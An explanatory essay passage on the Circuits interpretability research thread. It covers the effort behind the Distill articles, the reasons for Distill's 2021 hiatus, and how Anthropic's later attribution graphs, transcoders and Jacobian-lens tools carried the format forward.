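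Ding and colleagues became more cautious about the comparison. In the abstract of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". They left this out of the published abstract. In the discussion, they changed "a striking resemblance" between the mouse property and high-low frequency detectors to "closely parallels". Both versions of the discussion suggest only that brains and artificial networks may share the property.

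The mouse study wasn't designed to test the 2020 suggestion. That helps because the search could have turned up any kind of two-part structure, but it also means that nobody had specified in advance how close a match would count as a success. The two groups weren't entirely separate. *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn for discussing its connections to neuroscience, and she co-wrote the mouse study.

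No one has yet shown that the brain builds these neurons the way InceptionV1 does. Ding and colleagues examined wiring in a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's neurons with a map of their connections, and found that neurons tend to connect to others that tolerate more variation than they do. But this analysis began from only 19 neurons and didn't test whether separate fine-texture and smooth-texture inputs converge on a two-part neuron. Testing that would require tracing many inputs to the same cell, which Ding and colleagues expect to become possible as the map is completed.

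## What the articles cost and why Distill stopped publishing

The two most detailed case studies in the Circuits thread explain 25 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons. The Clarity team expected the study of the ten curve detectors to take a week, but it took months. The team initially worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for a paper, but by the end it thought a complete investigation would fill a book.

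### Effort on the record

The published figures on effort are few and rough, and they measure different things.

| Work | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| Understanding the curve detectors | Months, against an estimate of one week |
| Studying individual neurons | Thousands of hours |
| Making feature visualizations for whole networks | Up to hundreds of hours on graphics processors |
| An editor's help with one Distill article, as reported in 2018 | As much as 20 to 80 hours |
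| Editors' help with some early Distill articles, as reported in 2021 | More than 50 hours each |

Olah and colleagues cite the thousands of hours they spent studying neurons as a reason for believing that most neurons are understandable. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 hours, or about one full-time working year. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 neurons quite well. 2,000 hours would average 40 minutes for each of those neurons, though the true average could be several times higher.

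Extrapolating from the curve study gives a much larger number. If every ten neurons took one person two months, the least that "months" can mean, the whole network would take 2,000 months, or about 167 years.

The team answered that nobody has to study every family so closely. It agreed that spending so much energy on a handful of neurons may seem odd, but said that a family's main function is usually clear at a glance. It had understood the basics of the curve detectors as soon as it looked at them, and spent the months checking and extending that first impression. In the Tübingen experiments, however, people who judged neurons from their pictures were often wrong, and curves are easier to recognise than most features. A quick label for a less obvious family may need a lot of checking before anyone can rely on it.

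The curve work included two prototypes that weren't necessary for the explanation. One used the neurons to trace curves in photographs, and the other found butterflies and fitted smooth mathematical curves to their outlines. The team thought existing programs designed for tracing curves would probably do better. Other work from the same months was useful well beyond the ten neurons, because later researchers reused the drawn curves and the radial tuning curve.

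### Research costs and presentation costs

The articles end with notes on who did what. *Zoom In* lists contributions under writing, research and infrastructure, and *Curve Circuits* also includes interface design. The notes don't give hours, but they help separate the work of finding things out from the work of explaining them.

Some of the work was research that an ordinary PDF would also have required. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, Ludwig Schubert built a system for running experiments on many computers, and Chris Olah wrote the first hand-made curve circuit. Other work went into presentation. Shan Carter helped design the figure showing how the early families connect, and Chelsea Voss helped edit the text of *Curve Circuits*. Cammarata also built software to extract the figures so that readers could reproduce them in a notebook, a web page that contains code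 they can run.

The team needed much of the drawing for its own research, so only the later redesign was extra work for presentation. Olah made the first versions of many weight diagrams while working out what the early neurons did, and Cammarata later extended them for publication. Many figures in the curve study began as prototypes that Olah made in mid-2018, about two years before the article appeared.

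OpenAI Microscope, the online catalogue of neurons, also served both the team and its readers. OpenAI said when announcing it that visualizing neurons was tedious, even with open-source software, and that Microscope cut the time needed to explore them from minutes to seconds. The company called this speed essential to discovering unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check claims. For example, someone reading about the car neuron (4c:447) can look up the wheel and window detectors that feed it (4b:373 and 4b:237). Schubert, Carter and Michael Petrov were the main contributors, so three of the six people who wrote *Zoom In* also spent time building this tool.

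The only direct figures for time spent on presentation come from the journal's editors. In an update on the journal's first year, the editors of Distill (2018) wrote that mentoring the author of one article could take 20 to 80 hours. In *Distill Hiatus*, which announced the break, the editors of Distill (2021) recalled spending more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and writing in some early articles. They compared this to writing a short article of their own.

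These hours were in addition to the authors' own, and the early articles were older than the Circuits thread. Olah and Cammarata, who helped write *Distill Hiatus*, presumably needed less of this kind of help with their own articles. There appears to be no published estimate of the time spent on presentation for any Circuits article, so the author's extra hours in the break-even calculation are a guess.

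Most of the thread's authors worked at OpenAI, and *Zoom In* thanks the company for its support. Distill's editors volunteered on top of their regular jobs. An employer may be willing to pay for months of research on ten neurons, but a volunteer has much less reason to keep spending 50 hours on someone else's article.

### Keeping the figures working

Unlike an ordinary PDF, which needs almost no maintenance after publication, the Circuits articles depend on software and files that somebody has to maintain. Some of that software no longer works as published.

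The team made its feature visualizations with Lucid, an open-source library that runs on TensorFlow 1, the first version of Google's machine-learning software. Volunteers maintain Lucid and, according to its documentation, can't offer much technical support. Lucid's tutorial notebook runs on Colab, a Google service for running notebooks in the browser, and begins with a command that selects TensorFlow 1.

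Colab no longer accepts that command, according to a reply in the Google developer forum under *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab with tensorflow*. The blog post *Tensorflow 1.x in Google Colab* traces the change to Colab's update log of August 11, 2022, sixteen months after the ninth Circuits article. Any Circuits notebook that begins with the same command will now fail too. Readers can still run this kind of code, because the blog post describes a workaround that installs an older version of Python, and somebody has adapted a copy of Lucid to TensorFlow 2. But they can no longer start experimenting without any setup, as the notebooks were meant to let them do.

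In 2018 Distill's editors counted more than 6,000 people who had opened a notebook, only about 3% of those who had viewed an article with a notebook link. The rest would not notice a broken notebook, but the 3% probably include many of the people most likely to do similar research. The case for such narrow articles depends on saving those people time.

The weight explorer, which shows a neuron's strongest connections when a reader clicks its picture, is also stored separately from the articles. Olah and colleagues gave each neuron, including 4c:447 and 4b:237 from the car circuit, its own page in Google's cloud storage. A PDF of *Zoom In* on a Princeton University site shows this because it prints the web addresses behind the figures' links. If someone deleted those files, the articles would still display their text and main figures, but readers would lose their best protection against cherry-picked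 weights.

Microscope likewise depends on OpenAI's willingness to keep it running. The company's announcement was still online in August 2026, but that doesn't show that the tool is still available. Outsiders can replace some of what might be lost. Youngjin Shin's playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, recreates the method from the 2017 article for more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1. It covers only part of the network, and pictures can't replace the weights.

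Text-only copies lose much more. *Visualizing Weights* uses red, green and blue for three groups of inputs, and the caption explaining this is useless without the coloured grids. The curve study also loses its formulas, so the sentence introducing contribution to expected value breaks off where the formula should be. The worst case is *Curve Circuits*, where a text-only copy can contain the title, one caption and the acknowledgements but none of the argument. Readers who find these articles through a text-only archive or search tool may therefore get a much weaker explanation than the one published.

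### The failed theory behind the journal

Distill announced its hiatus on July 2, 2021. Olah and Cammarata, who led the Circuits thread, drafted the editorial with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. They planned a one-year break and said they might extend it indefinitely.

The editors founded Distill because they thought institutions didn't regard explanations, visualizations and interactive articles as real publications. They expected that if a proper journal published such work, its authors would earn academic credit and more people would produce it. In 2018 they still believed Distill served researchers mainly by making unusual formats legitimate.

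By 2021 the editors had abandoned this theory. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in a journal didn't persuade conservative ones. The editors gave no hiring or promotion data to support this, so it is best read as their impression from years of talking to authors.

In 2018, Distill's editors reported more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. They calculated that this citation average would have put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals, but acknowledged that a journal with only 12 papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones.

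In their essay on research debt, Olah and Carter had blamed the shortage of good explanations on the lack of recognition for writing them. The failure of Distill's theory doesn't prove them wrong, because authors may still need recognition that a journal like Distill can't give them. But the editors had come to think that the main obstacle was the effort each article takes and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills it requires.

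### Mentoring authors and judging them

The journal's biggest job behind the scenes was helping authors. The editors came to think a journal was a poor way to do this. A good mentor chooses a few people with similar interests and starts early in their projects, but a journal editor hears from everybody who submits an article, often after the author has settled its basic structure. Many authors also didn't realise how much work a Distill article would take.

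The same editor then had to accept or reject the article, which was hard on both sides because the author had come to rely on the editor as a supporter. By 2018, some editors were in what they called "paralyzing dual roles", and some authors had waited through a slow and indecisive review as a result. The editors changed the review rules that year, but they still described the same conflict in 2021.

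An editor who spent dozens of hours improving an article had sometimes done enough to count as a co-author, and some authors offered co-authorship. Accepting would have rewarded the editor fairly, but it would also have given them a personal interest in an article that the journal expected them to judge independently.

### Articles by the editors themselves

Critics complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors and called this a kind of corruption. The editors replied that few people had both the interest and the skills to write Distill articles, so they would inevitably write a substantial share themselves. Independent editors made the decisions on editors' articles. Even so, Distill had turned down several that it thought would have been valuable to readers, only because of how publishing them would look.

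The complaint had a factual basis. Olah is an author of 12 of the 30 articles and threads listed on Distill's home page, not counting two notices about the journal itself. This doesn't show that any decision was unfair, and later interpretability researchers relied on several of the 12. But an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the journal published so much of Olah's work because it was good or because he helped run the journal.

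The Circuits thread was especially open to this complaint. Two of the journal's editors were the thread's leading authors, and under its rules the existing authors decided what else to include. The editors thought their articles benefited the public, so they saw the appearance of corruption as a reason to doubt the journal structure.

### Slow review and self-publishing

The editors had wanted to review papers faster and more helpfully than other journals did. As they grew tired, their review process became slower and more like other journals', and they no longer knew whether its benefits justified the delay. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage others from starting something better, or lead them to imitate a model its founders no longer believed in.

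They now recommended self-publishing for most papers. Authors could use Distill's free template and put each article on a separate website, which would also give researchers from different institutions a neutral place to publish. The usual preprint server was neutral too, but it accepted only PDFs. They gave the example of an article on world models that the researcher David Ha and his collaborators had self-published.

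Self-publishing would remove formal review, but the editors doubted that this would be a great loss. They said that for every paper whose errors could harm the public, there are thousands that only a handful of researchers will read, often the same people who would have reviewed them. Informal comments from colleagues also tend to be quicker and more constructive than anonymous reviews. The editors had seen reviewers work much harder on published discussions, where their comments counted as a contribution and the paper clearly mattered to other researchers.

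The Circuits articles give this argument some support. The most serious tests of their feature visualizations came from the Tübingen group, which ran large experiments and published the results elsewhere. No ordinary review would have recruited hundreds of people for such tests. However, the group chose to test a method that many researchers used. A self-published article on a narrower subject might never attract a critic, and formal review at least guarantees that somebody outside the project reads it.

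### Burnout

Several editors burned out, and they thought the journal's structure was partly responsible. They wanted to mentor authors but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write articles themselves while running an independent journal. Their standards were also too high to meet, so volunteers who spent long hours on other people's articles still felt they were falling short. They never settled how much help they owed an author.

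Distill's editors were overstretched before the Circuits thread began. The 2018 update, published nineteen months before *Zoom In*, described them as severely over capacity and their way of mentoring as impossible to scale up. They hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics and to find a way of sharing early results, so that authors wouldn't hold work back until it was fully mature.

The thread format is consistent with both hopes, and seems to have been partly an attempt to make Distill articles less work to produce. It had limited success, because the researchers could publish each part as they finished it but still spent months on the ten curve detectors.

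### How far cost explains the hiatus

The editors said that effort was the main obstacle to producing more articles like these, though the hiatus doesn't prove that the articles weren't worth the effort. They also admitted that even a passionate group of volunteers, with relatively few articles to handle, couldn't sustain the level of editing they had aimed for. The effort also contributed to the conflict of roles, since editors would have had less reason to mentor authors if the articles had been easier to make.

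Distill's editors thought it had produced a lot of value through mentoring, its template, the encouragement of a community, and excellent articles by people involved with the journal. But they thought none of these depended on being a journal, and that the journal might even be getting in the way. They also offered the template free to other people, which suggests they still thought such articles were worth making.

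The editors' explanation deserves some suspicion, because people who have devoted years to a format would naturally prefer to blame the journal rather than the format. Self-publishing, which they recommend, removes the editor's 50 hours of work but doesn't make figures any easier to design. Without the editor's help, an author who lacks design skills must find a collaborator, learn design, or publish something plainer.

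Distill had published 12 papers by August 2018. If editors spent 50 hours helping authors with each paper, the work would have taken 600 hours, or about 15 weeks full-time. At 20 to 80 hours per paper, it would have taken between 240 and 960 hours. The real total was higher, because these figures leave out the time spent on rejected submissions and on running the journal. The workload was unsustainable for volunteers with other jobs, but one or two paid editors could have managed it.

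The editors considered handing Distill over to other people but decided against it because they felt protective of what they called its "weird and idiosyncratic vision". They preferred preserving the journal as it was to continuing it with weaker editing. They didn't discuss hiring staff in the announcement. The decision to stop was therefore partly about taste and control, not only about the hours the work took.

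On balance, the hiatus is good evidence that volunteers couldn't keep supporting these articles through a journal. It is much weaker evidence about whether the articles are worth the effort, because the editors never compared the hours spent on an article with the benefit to its readers. It is even weaker evidence about the Circuits research, most of which OpenAI's staff did, and which would have taken nearly as much work if they had published it as plain PDFs.

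### What the thread left unfinished

The editors allowed existing threads, including Circuits, to keep adding articles during the hiatus, and said they might still publish commentary in limited cases.

The thread published five of its nine articles in the ten weeks between January 27 and April 8, 2021, and nothing after April. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021*, an index of the year's papers, lists ten for the journal, so the thread accounted for about half of Distill's output that year. The hiatus announcement doesn't explain why the thread stopped. Olah and Cammarata were both writing articles and helping to run the journal, so exhaustion in one role could easily have affected the other, but this is only a guess.

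According to the thread's page, more articles and critical comments from experts are still to come, and the curve study is the first of three. The team began writing one paper about curves, then divided it into an article on how the neurons behave, one on how the network builds them, and one comparing different models. Only the first two appeared. The third would have tested universality, the thread's most weakly supported claim, on the feature the team understood best.

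The planned follow-ups on the dog-head circuit and on cancelled weights, which would have addressed known weaknesses in the weight diagrams, never appeared in the thread.

Little of the promised criticism appeared either. Distill's page for the thread lists nine articles and no separate commentaries. Nolan and Hawes's friendly comment appears inside *Branch Specialization*. The thread's rules allowed for criticism, but experts still had to write it unpaid.

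Outside contributions also fell short of early hopes. In his 2020 slides, Olah counted about ten researchers from several institutions working on circuits projects and mentioned multiple unpublished drafts, some of which may have become later articles in the thread. *Zoom In* also anticipated articles by Stefan Sietzen, who had commented on the team's work and taken many of its ideas further, but he isn't among the thread's nine authors. Outsiders could join a Slack channel, but writing in this format took design and programming skills as well as research.

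Distill had planned to try two threads and then decide whether the format worked. It ran a second thread, on self-organising systems, but its home page lists no evaluation of either.

The journal published two more articles after announcing the hiatus, both on September 2, 2021, and both about neural networks for graphs, which are data made up of objects and the links between them. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build such a network, and *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021) explains the design choices behind one. The editors had exempted papers already under review from the hiatus, which is probably why these two appeared after the announcement.

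One of the few outside reactions was a Telegram channel post titled *GNN Tutorial & Graph Convolution Intuition @ Distill*, which recommended both articles. Its author praised Distill's visualizations and hands-on examples, regretted the hiatus, and called the two articles "the last bow". Distill had planned a one-year break, but on June 30, 2026, almost five years after the break began, those articles were still the newest on its home page.

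## What later circuit publications kept of the format

The Circuits format moved to a company website less than six months after Distill announced its hiatus. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the search for circuits to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. All 25 authors, including Chris Olah, worked at the AI company Anthropic. Their paper opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles whose home page lists the Distill articles as its first entry.

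The new thread's founders wrote that interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles, and that they would previously have submitted theirs to Distill. Instead, they followed David Ha's example and built their own site. With the first paper they released exercises, rough video talks and descriptions of two internal tools. One of these, PySvelte, connects Python to interactive diagrams on a web page, so the team was building reusable parts for its figures from the start.

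The new thread belongs to one company's research team and isn't open to outside contributors as Distill was, although its founders allowed for collaborations with other institutions.

The later publications kept the short, early-stage articles. Anthropic's team has published collections of small notes since at least May 2023, and in the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026) it asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A line under the title names the editor as well as the authors. The editor is a paid Anthropic employee, which avoids the volunteer burnout that Distill suffered but gives up Distill's independence.

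### A graph for one prompt

The Clarity team's weight grids are hard to transfer to a language model. InceptionV1 applies the same weight to whatever lies one step up and to the left, so a grid of positions makes sense. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers calculate for each text which earlier tokens to take information from, so there is no fixed weight for "one step to the left". Vision transformers also use attention, so they present the same difficulty.

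Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Circuit Tracing* by drawing a new diagram, called an attribution graph, for each prompt (the text the model receives). The graph traces how the model arrived at its next token. To draw it, they record the model's attention patterns on that prompt and hold them fixed.

Most of the model's neurons are polysemantic, so the graph instead uses features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoders that Gorton used on InceptionV1. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder to imitate the output of the layers that process information within each token position, with only a few features active at once. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

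Most nodes in the graph represent one active feature at one token. Other nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs, and errors, which are the activity the transcoder failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret an error node, but it shows where the explanation is incomplete. The Circuits weight diagrams had no similar marker for the many small weights they left out.

An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

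A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 2 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the edge is 10. All the edges into a feature add up to its total before any threshold. Nick Cammarata and his co-authors had used the same multiplication on the curve detectors.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

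The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation on the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test is more demanding than Olah's removal of the detector for right-facing dog heads, because the explanation has to predict a particular new answer, not just a failure.

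### Text examples in place of pictures

Ameisen and colleagues replace the optimized images with real text snippets, which they still call feature visualizations. Highlights show how strongly the feature activates on each token, and a separate list gives the tokens the feature makes more or less likely as the model's next output.

The switch from optimized images to snippets probably loses less than it seems to, since people in the Tübingen experiments learned more from photographs than from optimized images. The snippets also range from the feature's strongest responses down towards zero, which partly addresses the finding that pictures of a neuron's extremes reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

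A list of snippets doesn't fit inside a diagram as a small picture does, so each node carries a short written label such as "say a capital", and the reader hovers over it to see the evidence. The team found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, though Lindsey and colleagues still describe their labels as very rough.

Ameisen and colleagues' work on addition showed that feature labels can be rough. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's response to every pair, much as Cammarata and his co-authors had plotted responses to drawn curves. One feature had looked from its snippets like a detector for sums that end in 5, but the plot showed that it responds more narrowly, to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Ameisen and colleagues expected their labels to be worse for vaguer subjects such as refusing a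 request, which involves dozens of features and where nobody can list every possible case.

Vision researchers still use the radial tuning curve, which shows responses instead of weights and so works for any kind of network.

### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The team prunes it by estimating how much each node influences the output. They first make all the edge weights positive and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path to the output and add up the products.

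Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40% directly from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, different thresholds gave these graphs:

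| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that remain in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers the score by 0.17. The lists of 50 connections in the Distill articles included no such score and ranked connections by the size of their weights. Ranking by influence on an actual output is an improvement, although the ranking applies only to the prompt being studied.

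Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers choose a smaller set of parts to show in the articles' figures. They deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour this selection accounts for, because they think a good figure leaves out necessary but boring parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics. These figures suit a reader who wants the main idea, but like the dog-head diagram, they don't show how much of the model's computation they leave out.

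### Supernodes and neuron families

Ameisen and colleagues group similar nodes into "supernodes", much as the Clarity team sorted neurons into families. In a prompt that leads the model to write the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues group the three features into one supernode.

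A neuron family is meant to describe a layer in general, whereas a supernode may suit only one prompt. Supernodes also repair a fault in the method by grouping the pieces of an idea that the transcoder has split up. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had divided the idea into many narrower features, and larger transcoders divided it further.

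Researchers still group nodes by hand. Lindsey and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand allows a researcher to arrange the nodes to suit a story, but the team fixed its labels and groups before measuring the effects of suppressing the groups. The Clarity team's families of neurons had less protection against this bias.

### Hours per prompt

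Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking it with experiments can take longer. In a plain-language post on the method, Anthropic says the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours before any checking. Researchers may give up on hopeless graphs sooner, which would reduce that time.

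Analyzing an attribution graph is far quicker than the months of work that Cammarata and his co-authors put into ten curve detectors, but it explains less. Their account applies to those ten neurons on any image, whereas an attribution graph explains one output for one prompt. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does on that prompt.

Attention causes some of the failures. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the interesting part, which is how the model's attention picked out that word. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in small transformers by studying attention directly, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards.

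The edges also only approximate influence in the original model. When the team suppressed one feature and measured the change in another, the results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, which is good enough for suggesting experiments. Predictions became much worse over many layers, so a long chain of edges deserves less trust than a short one.

### The return of the misleading weight

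Ameisen and colleagues would still prefer a diagram that holds for every input, as a weight diagram does, and they say their per-prompt graphs fall short of this. But their transcoder allows something like the Clarity team's expanded weights, because multiplying a feature's output weights by a later feature's input weights gives a connection that doesn't depend on the prompt.

For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. Because millions of features share the same channel, interference can produce a large weight between two features that never fire together, and such a weight has no effect. In 2026 experiments, Turner, Wu and Batson found the same kind of interference in a much smaller model.

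One correction weights each connection by how active its source is when its target is active:

corrected weight = w × (average of a(s) × a(t)) / (average of a(t)).

A weight of 5 between features that never fire together becomes 0. A weight of 1 becomes 4 if the source always has an activation of 4 when the target fires. This adjustment removed many of the unrelated connections from the game feature's list.

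Ameisen and colleagues say that the correction handles inhibition poorly. In InceptionV1, when an early detector for bowl-shaped curves fires strongly, it helps push the later arch detector's activation to zero. The product of the two activations is then also zero, so successful inhibition shrinks the corrected weight. Ranking the model's connections by corrected weight would therefore tend to hide the inhibition between opposite orientations.

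### Named credit and invited critics

The thread kept Distill's notes on who did what. Elhage and colleagues mark core research and core infrastructure contributors with symbols beside their names. *Circuit Tracing* gives the interactive interface its own heading in the contribution statement. Its 27 authors include Olah and Shan Carter, who had complained in 2017 that researchers get no credit for explanation. Lindsey and colleagues call the interface one of their most important contributions, because the raw graphs are not much use without it.

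Ameisen and colleagues also thank more than 30 people, including Liv Gorton and Rohin Shah, for comments on an early version. This is the informal review that Distill's editors had recommended. It probably catches many mistakes, but readers can't tell from a list of names what the reviewers objected to or whether the authors changed anything.

Public commentary, a promised part of the Distill thread that mostly never appeared, returned in 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares part of a language model's activity to the "global workspace" in a theory of how information becomes available to conscious thought. Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond and collected their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

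Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to those questions. They italicized their discussion of findings made after their first draft, so readers can see some of what the exchange produced, which is more of a review than most journals show.

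However, Anthropic chose the commentators, and these two have an obvious interest in a paper that extends their own theory to AI. Commentary also can't replace experiments by outsiders. The Tübingen group could download InceptionV1 and test the Clarity team's method on the same network, but Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers have to repeat its methods on other models.

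### Ranked words instead of a circuit

The workspace paper keeps the interactive figures but changes what they show. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the activity at any layer and token into a ranked list of words the activity tends to make the model output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues compute how a small change at that layer would alter the model's final layer, then average the effect over many positions in a thousand texts. The model's output step converts the result into word scores.

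The interactive viewer shows a table of the top word for every token and layer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told to count to five while introspecting. Its output is just the count, but the table also contains "halfway" and "done", which aren't in the prompt either. A reader can pin a word and follow its rank through the layers.

These labels come straight from the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to inspect snippets and invent a name, which is one of the slowest steps in making an attribution graph. But the labels are cruder. The basic lens can label only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model.

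Averaging can also hide an effect, as it did with InceptionV1's expanded weights. Activity that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half would score near zero. This limits what the lists can show, but Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the word's use in one text.

The table shows which ideas are present but not which connections produced them, so a reader of the Distill articles might wish for an explanation of the mechanism. The thread still includes work on connections, such as a note in the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* on using a feature's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

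### Who can afford the format

Since 2021, circuit researchers have saved the most work by reusing tools. The Clarity team designed many figures for a single article, whereas Anthropic's graph interface works for any prompt, so each new graph takes little extra work. Anthropic's team also trains a transcoder once and uses it in all its later case studies.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing needed to train transcoders for two of Google's openly available Gemma 2 models. On an H100, a powerful graphics processor, training would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. At an assumed $3 an hour, one run would cost roughly $630 for the smaller model and $11,500 for the larger. A university group could afford either, but it would find it much harder to match a team of 27 authors, some of whom specialise in infrastructure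 and interfaces.

Outsiders can now publish an interactive figure about an open model without designing one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that makes attribution graphs for popular open models and includes the same interactive viewer as the 2025 papers. The library has a web interface hosted by Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of language models. The site also offers Jacobian-lens readings, and its blog, *The Residual Stream*, introduced a standard engine for interpretability work in August 2026.

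Custom explanations still take a great deal of work to produce. Distill's editors suggested VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization, for authors who didn't want to publish alone. A workshop can publish these explanations but doesn't make them easier to produce. AI tools that write code may reduce the hours spent programming a figure, perhaps by a lot, but they help less with deciding what the figure should show.

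Small groups can therefore use the format if an existing viewer suits their subject. Inventing a new kind of figure, as the Clarity team did with its weight diagrams and Anthropic did with its graphs, is still easier with an employer that will pay researchers and designers to work together for months. The companies that can do this also build the models and decide which ones outsiders may inspect.
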